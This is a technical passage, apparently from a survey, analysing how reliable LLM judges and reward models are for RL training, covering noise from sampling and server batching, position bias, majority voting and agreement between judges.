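Yagubyan's judges also scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 10, 50 times. The average scores of the two answers to a task differed by just 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Across all tasks, neither judge scored one model's answers significantly higher than the other's. But when the judges had to compare the answers, they usually picked a winner. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise comparisons can turn weak or non-existent preferences into verdicts that look decisive.

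That may be true, but the significance test is weak evidence for it. If GPT-4o gave the better answer on some tasks and the worse one on others, real differences would cancel out over the 29 tasks. The scale may also be part of the problem. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the judges had little room to score one good answer above another, while a direct comparison has no such limit.

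Scoring each answer separately was also noisy. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, so the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 0.85. If the noise is roughly normal and one answer is truly 0.36 points better, scoring each answer once would rank them correctly about 66% of the time.

The intraclass correlations greatly overstate how well the judges separate similar responses to the same prompt. The absolute-agreement reliability of a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, but these figures include differences between tasks, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group mean. For two answers whose true scores are 0.36 points apart, the true-score variance is 0.065 and the noise variance is 0.359, so the within-prompt reliability is 0.065 / (0.065 + 0.359), or about 0.15. Reliability would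 be higher in a group with some clearly bad responses.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Most of the variation comes from deliberate randomness. At each step, a language model computes a number $z_i$ for every possible next token and converts these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a judge is about to write "true" or "false", and the logit for "true" is higher by 1. It will write "true" 73% of the time at sampling temperature $T = 1$ and 84% of the time at $T = 0.6$. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability approaches 100%. Many judges write an explanation before the verdict, so a different word early in the explanation can also lead to a different verdict.

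Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling randomness, but not all of the variation in a judge's verdicts. In Yagubyan's test, it reduced the mean flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the servers. Answer order could also explain them, because the main experiment showed the two answers in random order and the temperature test repeated the same comparison. A deterministic judge that always prefers the first answer would have a flip rate of about 50% under random ordering, and one task reached 50% at temperature zero.

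*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) gives better evidence that some variation remains. Four newer judges on Google's cloud platform made each comparison ten times at temperature zero, and the model version that the servers reported never changed. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9% overall and about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 0.13% of verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 5 to 10%. In a pilot, reversing the order of the answers left the flip rate almost unchanged (2.86% against 2.89% for one judge), so order effects don't explain these flips.

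Gemini's flips had little effect on the leaderboard because each model's position depends on 500 prompts, and most of the errors cancelled out. A GRPO advantage depends on a few scores for one prompt, so a flip that barely affects the leaderboard can still change the advantage.

The usual explanation for variation at temperature zero starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. A server processes requests from several users in a batch, and the batch size can affect how the graphics chip splits up its sums. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores depending on how busy the server is. This usually has no visible effect, but if two tokens are nearly tied,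 it can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the text. Ayyagari also lists as possible causes differences between hardware versions and models that send tokens to different internal "expert" networks depending on which other requests are in the batch. The experiments did not isolate any of these causes.

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, came closer to testing the batching explanation. They had planned to study whether a judge can tell from a partly finished solution if the final answer will be right. They preregistered the study, fixing the pass marks before collecting the data, and the judge had to prove stable before the main study could begin. The judge failed in two separate campaigns. Together these made 52,988 request attempts, but the two decisive results rest on 31 groups of solutions and 100 repeated requests.

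The 100 repeated requests came from the second campaign. The judge, a Qwen model on a shared commercial server, ranked ten candidate solutions at a time. At least 24 hours later, Zhu and Zhang resent exactly the same requests. They required 99% of the rankings to match, and only 78% did. Every request arrived, every response was in the right format, and the server reported no change in the model.

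They first suspected that the provider had changed something overnight, so they ran follow-up experiments, which the total of 52,988 does not include:

- **Timing.** Rankings matched 80.5% of the time within a day and 80.0% between days. Waiting overnight made no difference.
- **Provider.** Models from four providers had median same-day agreement between 74% and 88%. The version identifiers that some providers attach to their responses did not predict which repeats would match.
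- **Server load.** Zhu and Zhang ran an open model on their own server, with software designed to give the same result whatever the batch size. Agreement was 98.7% when the server was quiet and 89.3% when it was also handling eight other streams of requests.

The load test shows that busy servers can cause this much instability. It does not prove that batching caused the failures on the commercial servers, whose traffic outsiders can't see, and it covered only one model and one software setup. But when developers host their own judge, an audit on an idle server could make the judge look steadier than it will be during training. RuscaRL, for example, sends its judge thousands of requests in every training step. Zhu and Zhang recommend measuring stability under a realistic load.

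### Small differences and strict measures

In Zhu and Zhang's first campaign, the judge read part of a solution to an arithmetic problem and gave the probability that the final answer would be correct. When it scored the same text again, the probability typically changed by only 0.007, well within the limit of 0.03. But each problem had four candidate solutions, and the order of their probabilities changed a great deal. The median rank correlation between the first and second scores was 0.40, below the required 0.90, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

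This happened because the judge had almost nothing to rank. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all correct or all wrong, and the judge gave them nearly identical probabilities. The smallest gap between the probabilities of two solutions in a group was typically about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, millions of times smaller than the judge's normal variation. Zhu and Zhang attribute this to their choice of problems. When they later built sets with one correct solution and nine containing deliberate mistakes, the judge ranked the correct solution above a wrong one in 76% to 99% of comparisons, depending on the size of the mistake, though the kind of mistake mattered more.

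Dividing by the standard deviation has a similar effect in GRPO. Rewards of 0.990, 0.991, 0.992 and 0.993 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the small differences are noise, the policy receives full-sized updates in random directions. An audit should therefore report both the typical spread of scores within a group and how much a score changes when the same response is scored again.

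The level of agreement also depends on how it is measured. In the 100 repeated rankings from the second campaign, 78% matched exactly, but 95% had the same top candidate, and 98.6% of candidate pairs kept the same order. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed only by a swap of two neighbours. For a developer who trains only on the top-ranked response, 95% is the relevant figure, and requiring exact matches would be needlessly strict. Zhu and Zhang recommend choosing a measure that fits the intended use before seeing the data, because afterwards it is easy to pick the one that looks best.

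An earlier version of the judge in the first campaign answered "A" or "B", one of which stood for "correct". When Zhu and Zhang reversed the meanings of the letters, the ranking of the solutions tended to reverse as well, with a median correlation of −0.63. The judge's bias toward a letter affected its answers about as much as its assessment of the solution did. Repeating the question with the same letters would not have revealed this bias.

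### Graders that always return the same score

A repeat audit is no use for most trained reward models. These are language models with a final layer that outputs one number instead of a choice of words. They don't sample their output, so they give the same response the same score every time, apart from rounding differences.

If a grader is deterministic, a developer can edit a response in a way that should not affect its quality and check whether the score changes. Any change must come from the edit, so scoring each version once is enough. For example, if a reward model gives higher scores to answers with blank lines between paragraphs, the policy can learn to add them.

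The *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), software from the research organisation RAND, automates this kind of test for prompted judges. A language model edits the response by changing only its layout (blank lines, extra spaces or indentation), paraphrasing it, or making it longer or shorter while keeping the same facts. A second model checks the edited versions, and a person can accept, correct or reject each one. The harness also sends the judge unchanged copies, so it can serve as a repeat audit.

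Dev and colleagues tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. On two safety benchmarks, FORTRESS and HarmBench, the judges mainly gave yes-or-no verdicts. On PERSUADE, a collection of school essays, they gave marks from 1 to 6. These are the average percentages of verdicts that matched the expected label:

| Version of the response | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
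|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 83.3 | 68.2 | 37.5 |
| Layout changed (three tests) | 72.5 to 82.5 | 50.0 to 61.7 | 35.0 to 52.5 |
| Paraphrased | 57.5 | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| Made longer | 65.0 | 76.7 | 42.5 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes cause larger drops than wording changes, except on FORTRESS. The results on unchanged copies make this less convincing. On PERSUADE, the judges did about as badly on unchanged essays as on essays with a new layout, so the layout can't be the main reason for the low scores. They did better on paraphrased essays than on unchanged ones, probably because of the small sample rather than the paraphrasing, since most tests used only about ten items. HarmBench is the only one of the three benchmarks where layout changes lowered the results and paraphrasing didn't.

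The percentages also mix two problems, because a judge can miss the expected label by being inconsistent or by being consistently wrong. To measure stability alone, a developer can compare the judge's scores for the original and edited versions, then subtract the disagreement that unchanged copies produce. Checking the edits by hand also helps, because a longer version "with additional explanation" may be a better essay that deserves a higher score.

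A grader that gives every response the same score would pass all of these stability tests, so the harness also includes edits that should change the verdict. In one test, it inserted violations into records of AI agents at work. Three of the judges gave the expected verdict on 87.5% of the altered records, while Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, did so on 68.75%.

RETA, short for "reliable at η", is a metric for reward models. It takes the fraction η of responses that the reward model scores highest and averages their quality according to a trusted scorer, called the oracle. With 100 responses and η set to 0.1, it would be the average oracle score of the reward model's top ten. A reward model that gives high scores to long, empty answers would do badly on RETA even if it repeated its scores perfectly. Despite its name, RETA measures validity rather than stability, and it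 can only be as good as the oracle.

### What averaging repairs

A majority vote combines verdicts from several calls, as averaging combines scores. On the SummaC summaries, Haldar and Hockenmaier compared a single run, a majority vote over three runs, and a run without sampling. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on summaries that humans labeled consistent and the accuracy on those they labeled inconsistent.

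| Judge | Single run (mean ± standard deviation) | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1 ± 2.06 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 ± 0.50 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4 ± 0.32 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Voting improved accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points, a small gain that seems real, and tripled the number of calls. Turning off sampling seems to make little difference to accuracy. Haldar and Hockenmaier say it hurts accuracy, but the drops they report are no larger than the normal spread between runs.

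More votes bring diminishing returns. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Three votes raised this to about 90%, eleven to 95% and twenty to about 97%. On the harder half of the tasks, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. These figures compare the judge with its own majority verdict, so they measure how quickly its verdicts stabilize, not how often they are correct.

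Majority voting can make a judge less accurate. If the judge gives the correct verdict on a criterion only 40% of the time, the majority of eleven independent votes will be correct 25% of the time, whereas a judge that is correct 70% of the time would improve to 92%.

The number of calls needed depends heavily on which reliability the developer starts from. By the Spearman-Brown formula, GPT-4o-mini's overall reliability of 0.58 would rise to 0.80 with three calls per response. Reaching 0.80 would take 23 calls for two answers 0.36 points apart, where the within-prompt reliability was about 0.15. If every verdict in RuscaRL needed that many, a training step would require about 135,000 judge calls instead of 5,888. A rubric reward shouldn't need so many, because it already combines verdicts on about a dozen criteria and some of their random errors cancel out.

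Near-ties are harder to fix. Zhu and Zhang simulated the first campaign with up to 500 samples per measurement, or 748,000 calls in total. The median rank correlation rose to only 0.57, and none of the 500 simulated audits reached 0.90. If all the responses in a group are equally good, averaging reduces the noise, but GRPO then divides by a standard deviation that has shrunk by the same factor, so the advantages are as large and as random as before.

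Averaging can reduce a systematic bias only if the calls differ in whatever triggers it. To reduce their judge's bias toward one letter, Zhu and Zhang asked every question twice, swapped the meanings of "A" and "B" the second time, and averaged the two results. This cancelled most of the bias but required two calls per measurement.

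## Swapping the order of two responses

Reversing the order of two responses can change a judge's verdict far more often than repeating the comparison does. On a benchmark of hard questions, Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, almost always gave the same verdict when a comparison was repeated, but 37% of its verdicts changed when the order was reversed.

### The test step by step

1. Show the judge the prompt with response X first and response Y second, and ask which is better.
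2. Ask again with Y first and X second.
3. Translate both answers from positions into responses. "First" means X in the original order and Y in the reversed one.
4. Count the pairs for which both answers name the same response, and divide by the total number of pairs.

The result is the position-swap consistency. Without the third step, a judge that answers "first" both times would look consistent even though it picked a different response each time.

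The practice goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which found strong position bias in all the judges it tested, mostly towards the first response. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls the share of verdicts that stay the same after the swap "position consistency" and the share that change the "conflict rate". Other papers call the conflict rate the inconsistency rate or the position flip rate.

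### Consistency, direction and accuracy

Suppose three judges each compare 100 pairs of responses in both orders, with no ties allowed, and each pair has a reference label for the better response.

| | First-slot judge | Balanced judge | Steady judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better response both times | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Picks the worse response both times | 10 | 10 | 36 |
| Picks the first position both times | 30 | 15 | 2 |
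| Picks the second position both times | 0 | 15 | 2 |
| **Position-swap consistency** | 70% | 70% | 96% |
| **Share of all verdicts for the first position** | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| **Accuracy, averaged over both orders** | 75% | 75% | 62% |
| **Correct in both orders** | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The first-slot judge and the balanced judge are equally consistent, but only the first-slot judge favors one position overall. The balanced judge's changes cancel out in the total, but they still affect individual pairs, which the reward depends on.

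The steady judge is by far the most consistent and also the least accurate on average. Its extra consistency comes entirely from pairs that it gets wrong in both orders. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from comparing two ways of letting GPT-4.1 revise its own judging instructions as it worked. On a benchmark of answers about images, one version was consistent on 80.5% of pairs and the other on 94.0%, but they judged almost the same share correctly in both orders (64.6% and 64.8%). The more consistent version was therefore wrong in both orders on 29% of pairs, compared with 16% for the other.

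Similar accuracy in the two orders can hide changed verdicts, so developers need to compare the verdicts pair by pair. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for image generation, reports that Qwen3.5-9B was about equally accurate in both orders but changed its verdict on 54.7% of pairs. Developers can find the direction of a bias by measuring accuracy separately for each position of the correct response. The first-slot judge is right 90% of the time when the better response comes first and 60% when it comes second. For SpeechJudge, a judge of audio clips, *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) reports an average gap of 29.4 percentage points in favour of the second position.

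The direction of the bias depends on the judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) sorted the order-affected verdicts of three judges on a set of summaries:

| Judge | First position both times | Second position both times | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

All three leaned towards the second position, the opposite of most judges in 2023, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so almost without exception.

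### Changes caused by noise, and the effect of ties

Sampling noise would have changed some verdicts even without the swap. By the reasoning in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), noise alone can't make the two verdicts differ more than 50% of the time if the judge has to pick a winner. A higher rate is therefore evidence of position bias, but a lower rate could come from either noise or bias.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistency of 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 1,120 pairs. Noise alone can't explain the Llama result, because it would produce inconsistency of at most two thirds even if the judge could declare ties. To tell whether noise explains the other two results, a developer would have to repeat some comparisons in the same order and see how often the verdict changes.

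Ties also affect how consistent a judge can be by chance. *mimeo* (2026) points out that this chance level depends on how often the judge declares a win, a loss or a tie. In that paper's tests of expert-derived instructions for AI agents, Claude Opus 5 kept the same verdict on answer quality for 54% of swapped pairs in one experiment and 75% in another. These figures are hard to interpret without the judge's tie rate.

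A judge that often declares ties can look consistent even if it answers at random. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared responses on five criteria and declared a tie on 94.6% of pairs for safety but only 13.8% for overall quality. A judge that chose verdicts at random, with the same rate of ties and its other verdicts split evenly, would give the same verdict in both orders on about 90% of pairs for safety and 39% for overall quality.

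### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments over 118 runs. The test data were 2,391 pairs with human preferences from MT-Bench, 350 items labeled for objective correctness from JudgeBench, and 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected response from RewardBench. The study ran all the judges at temperature zero and, where possible, turned off or reduced reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, so the results may not carry over to judges that reason at length.

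The paper's main statistics are:

- **Exact match:** the share of pairs on which the judge agrees with the human label, leaving out pairs that the humans called ties.
- **Kappa deflation:** exact match minus Cohen's kappa with the same human labels.
- **Test-retest reliability:** Krippendorff's alpha between three to five runs of the same judge.
- **Position flip rate:** the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the order is reversed.
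- **Position bias:** the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts for the first position, over both orders.

On MT-Bench, exact match was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge by kappa, had an exact match of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. But correcting for that would only lower 0.849 to 0.77. At the same chance rate, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 67%, so the kappa calculation probably includes the human ties that exact match leaves out. If so, about half of the gap comes from comparing different sets of pairs. The advice to report kappa is still sound, but the gap doesn't measure how much chance inflates raw agreement.

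Judges' rankings also depend on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Part of the reason is that the judges' kappas span only 13.5 points on MT-Bench, compared with 60.4 on JudgeBench, so a small difference on MT-Bench can move a judge several places. The benchmarks also test different abilities, since a judge can recognize which answer people prefer without knowing which one is correct. A developer choosing a judge for mathematics or code would therefore learn little from its rank on MT-Bench.

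Position flip rates usually rose on the harder benchmark too. The median rose from 0.09 on MT-Bench to 0.17 on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rate tripled from 0.127 to 0.380. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell.

### How a judge can be repeatable and biased

Two judges had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10. Norman and colleagues call this combination the consistency–bias paradox. The table compares them with two others:

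| Judge | Test-retest, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.367 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

A judge can have both high test-retest reliability and a large position bias, because repeats keep the order fixed. A judge that always picked the first response would have perfect test-retest reliability and the largest possible position bias, 0.5. Qwen's alpha of 0.992, with three possible verdicts, means that two runs in the same order disagreed on at most about 0.5% of pairs. Reversing the order changed the verdict on 18.9%, so almost all of those changes came from the order rather than noise. For Minimax, the same calculation allows up to 7.5% disagreement between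 repeats, so noise could account for a good part of its 18.1%.

The position bias figures are harder to interpret. In a test without ties, a judge whose verdict on a pair survives the swap has picked each position once, so only flipped verdicts add to the bias, and it can't be more than half the flip rate. Qwen's position bias is slightly higher than its entire flip rate, and nine of the 17 judges with both figures exceed the limit. The two statistics come from separate runs, but that can hardly explain the discrepancy for a judge as repeatable as Qwen. Ties might explain it. If a tie counts as a failure to pick the first response, a judge with no position bias that declares ties 38% of the time would score 0.19. The flip rates don't have this problem, and they are enough to show that Qwen is repeatable but sensitive to order.

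Swapping the order of two responses doesn't detect length bias, and the evidence on whether judges have this bias is mixed. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the judges' verdicts and the difference in length. But ten of the twelve judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested favoured the longer response more often than human annotators did on the same pairs.

### The proposed protocol and its cutoffs

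Norman and colleagues turn their findings into a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" for anyone about to deploy a judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to any exact-match figure, and treat it as the main result.
2. Run each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Measure test-retest reliability over at least three runs at temperature zero, with caching off so that the software can't return a stored answer.
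4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The steps are sensible, but little evidence supports the two cutoffs. They first appear in a hypothesis that at least one judge would exceed both. Norman and colleagues recorded it on 14 April 2026, before testing the newest models, and based it on patterns in their earlier results. They state that this was not a formal preregistration. The earlier results already included Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the prediction was true when they made it, and none of the newer judges met both conditions. They also trained no policies, so their results can't show that a bias of 0.09 is safe for training and one of 0.11 isn't.

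A more practical gap in the protocol is that it reports position bias but not the flip rate. Minimax M2.7 passes easily with a bias of 0.020, although almost one in five of its MT-Bench verdicts changed when the two responses swapped places. A developer who wants to use pairwise verdicts as rewards should also report the flip rate and how often verdicts change when the comparison is repeated in the same order.

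### From verdicts to rewards

GRPO needs one number per response, while a pairwise judge gives one verdict per pair. *IRPM* (2026) describes comparing the responses to the same prompt with each other as a common way to bridge this. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the average win rate, which for a group of $G$ responses is

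$$r_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if response $i$ beats response $j$ and 0 if it loses. In a group of eight, a response that wins five of its seven comparisons gets 5/7, or 0.71.

The number of judge calls grows with the square of the group size:

| Responses in the group | One score each | Every pair, one order | Every pair, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
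| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |

Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge on groups of eight responses took roughly six times as long as training with a judge that scored each response separately, so they abandoned larger pairwise experiments. For RuscaRL, which grades with rubrics, pairwise judging would take fewer calls. Comparing every pair of responses in both orders would need 3,584 calls for the 64 prompts in each step, while checking every criterion separately takes 5,888.

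Other designs need fewer calls. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) lets only the winners of each round advance, which cut the calls per prompt from 28 to 21 and the training time from 88.6 to 67.8 hours, with a better final score. Comparing every response with one fixed reference answer would take eight calls, or 16 in both orders, but *Think Before You Score* warns that the rewards then depend on the chosen reference.

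When rewards are win rates, the average reward in a group is always 0.5, however good or bad the responses are, because each comparison produces one win. The reward curve therefore can't show whether the policy is improving, so Liu and colleagues tracked progress by comparing their policies' answers with GPT-4o's. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO still trains each response to beat the others in its group, even though no update can raise the group's total reward. This is what a developer wants, provided the judge's verdicts reflect quality.

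### What running both orders cancels

Suppose eight responses are equally good and the judge always picks whichever comes first. If the training system runs each pair once and always puts the lower-numbered response first, response 1 wins all seven comparisons and response 8 loses all seven. Their advantages are +1.53 and −1.53, so training strongly favors response 1 over response 8 even though they are equally good. Randomizing the order of each pair stops the numbering from deciding the winner, but the rewards are just as meaningless because they then depend on the random order.

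Running both orders fixes this. Every response then wins once and loses once against every other, so all the rewards are 0.5 and the policy learns nothing from the group, as it should. Likewise, in any single pair where the judge follows position, each response wins once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording an inconsistent verdict as a tie, which means setting $s_{ij}$ to ½. If a developer can make two calls per pair, reversing the order in the second call is better than repeating the first, because it reduces position bias as well as sampling noise.

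Swapping the order can also hide real preferences. If a judge slightly prefers X but favours the first position more strongly, the two verdicts conflict and X gets half a point, the same as if the responses were equal. *Who Judges Matters* makes this point about measuring judges' preferences for particular model families. It estimates that about 88% of one Gemma judge's choices followed the first position, so few real preferences could remain after the swap. At Qwen 3 8B's flip rate on JudgeBench, about ten of the 28 pairs in a group of eight responses would end as ties. Responses from a single policy are often more alike than benchmark pairs, so the number of ties in training could well be higher.

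Two responses that tie don't necessarily get the same reward, since each is also compared with six others. Dropping the inconsistent pairs would be worse, because responses would then have different numbers of opponents and a win rate could depend on which comparisons were kept.

### Order effects without a second response

Graders that score one response at a time have no pair to swap, but the order of other parts of the prompt can affect them. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested judges that choose a score from a list of five options, and changed the order of the scores in the list. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. Some judges strongly favoured certain positions, which differed from model to model.

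Averaging ten judgments with the options in balanced orders matched human judgments better than ten judgments in the usual order in eight of twelve combinations of judge and dataset. The gains came from the judges with the strongest bias, and the other four comparisons were inconclusive. Earlier work that Mikhailov and colleagues cite found that the order of the criteria can also matter when a judge scores several in one prompt. A developer can test for this by shuffling the criteria and counting how many verdicts change.

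## Comparing different judges on the same responses

A judge can give almost the same scores each time it grades the same responses and still disagree widely with another judge. Combining their scores can improve a reward, but only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes.

### A two-judge audit in full

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task such as writing insecure code starts to give harmful answers on unrelated topics. The tested models completed sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each completion from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. Because the conclusions depend on a single judge, the study includes the kind of audit a developer might run on a reward grader, although nobody trained a model on these scores.

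The audit set had 100 completions from five models, split about evenly among low, middling and high scores. About half came from models trained on insecure code. GPT-4.1-mini, a second judge from another company, scored them with the same prompt. Haiku also scored them three more times at temperature zero and once at 0.3.

| Comparison | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku and GPT-4.1-mini | Krippendorff's alpha, interval | 0.627 |
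| | Pearson correlation | 0.656 |
| | Spearman rank correlation | 0.602 |
| | Weighted kappa, scores sorted into three bands | 0.651 |
| | Mean absolute difference | 2.27 points |
| Haiku repeated at temperature 0 | ICC, consistency | 0.977 |
| | Completions with identical scores in all runs | 94% |
| | Mean standard deviation per completion | 0.09 points |
| Haiku at temperature 0.3 and at 0 | Spearman rank correlation | 0.96 |
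| | Mean absolute difference | 0.21 points |

Changing the judge moved scores more than ten times as far as changing Haiku's temperature did. Part of the gap arose because GPT-4.1-mini was stricter, with an average score of 3.23 against Haiku's 4.37. Its scores were also more extreme, with 81% of them at either 0 or 10, compared with 39% of Haiku's. GRPO would subtract a constant difference in strictness, but that difference accounts for at most a quarter of the average squared disagreement. The averages differ by 1.14 points, or 1.3 when squared, while the average squared disagreement must be at least 2.27², or 5.2.

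The Pearson correlation ignores differences in both level and spread, and it is only slightly higher than alpha. It also matches GRPO most closely, because within a response group it equals the correlation between the advantages the two judges would produce. The value of 0.656 comes from completions of many different sentences, picked to cover the whole scale, and would probably be lower in a group of similar responses to one prompt.

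Noise can't explain most of the disagreement either. In classical test theory, random error multiplies the correlation between two judges by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Haiku's reliability is 0.977. Schreiber and Goldstein did not repeat GPT-4.1-mini's scoring, but Yagubyan measured a reliability of 0.77 for that model at temperature 1, on different material. With those values, the correlation without noise would be 0.656 / √(0.977 × 0.77), or about 0.76, so the two judges would still often disagree about which completions are better. Averaging repeated scores from Haiku would raise the correlation from 0.656 to at most 0.664.

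Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that their alpha is just below the customary threshold of 0.667 and offer Haiku's repeatability as a mitigating factor. But that repeatability makes the low alpha more worrying, because it rules out noise in Haiku's scores, which would have been the most harmless explanation.

They also checked whether both judges' scores show the same difference between models trained on insecure code and models trained on secure code. On a scale where 10 is fully aligned, the insecure-code models scored higher by 1.04 points with Haiku and 0.54 with GPT-4.1-mini, the opposite of the effect under study. This doesn't contradict the effect, because the sample mixed affected and unaffected models and the selection by score distorts the averages. For the same reasons, the check can't show whether the study's conclusions would hold with a different judge.

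Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, using three judges from different providers and 200 outputs per metric. Alpha ranged from 0.421 to 0.679. It was highest for the factual correctness of answers to questions, but the same metric reached only 0.547 on summaries, where judges have more latitude. When GPT-4o-mini scored the same output ten times, its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between judges ranged from 0.100 to 0.221, depending on the metric. If the other two judges are as consistent as GPT-4o-mini, this noise accounts for about 18% of the variance between judges on the metric with the least spread and 6% on the metric with the most.

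### Judges that make the same mistakes

High agreement between judges can hide a problem that low agreement would reveal to a developer. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges: Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. The four datasets were LLMBar (419 adversarial pairs of answers), PandaLM (894 pairs), Chatbot Arena (1,997 pairs) and a set of 200 graded answers to technical questions.

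Using a bigger or newer judge rarely improved accuracy measurably. Moving from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%, with a smaller gain on Chatbot Arena. No other difference between neighbouring models was statistically significant after correction for the 18 tests. On PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%).

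Yang and colleagues then called each judge several times at temperature 0.7 and took a majority vote. They measured the error correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if the votes' errors on an item are independent and 1 if the votes are always right or wrong together. On LLMBar, $\rho$ was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax.

Suppose two judges each give the correct true-or-false verdict 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of items and both are wrong on 9%. They agree on 58% of items, and 84% of those verdicts are correct. If their errors have a positive correlation $\rho$, the chance that both are right rises to $p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is each judge's accuracy, and the chance that both are wrong rises by the same amount. At a correlation of 0.68, they agree on 87% of items, but 73% of those verdicts are correct.

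To predict the accuracy of a larger jury, Yang and colleagues give each item its own probability $q$ that a vote on it will be correct:

$$q\sim\text{Beta}\big(ps,\,(1-p)s\big),\qquad s=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

When $\rho$ is high, $q$ is close to 0 or 1 for most items. Nearly every vote is right on some items and nearly every vote is wrong on the others, so a majority vote changes little. For judges with 70% accuracy, the formulas give:

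| Error correlation | Two judges agree | Correct when they agree | Majority of three correct | Majority of five correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 0.20 | 66% | 80% | 74% | 76% |
| 0.68 | 87% | 73% | 71% | 71% |
| 0.95 | 98% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Developers who use an agreement cutoff can therefore choose the wrong pair of judges. If half of the correct verdicts are "true" and mistakes are equally common in both directions, Cohen's kappa is 0.16 for the independent judges and 0.73 for those with a correlation of 0.68. A developer who required a kappa of at least 0.667 would reject the independent judges, even though their votes are more useful to combine.

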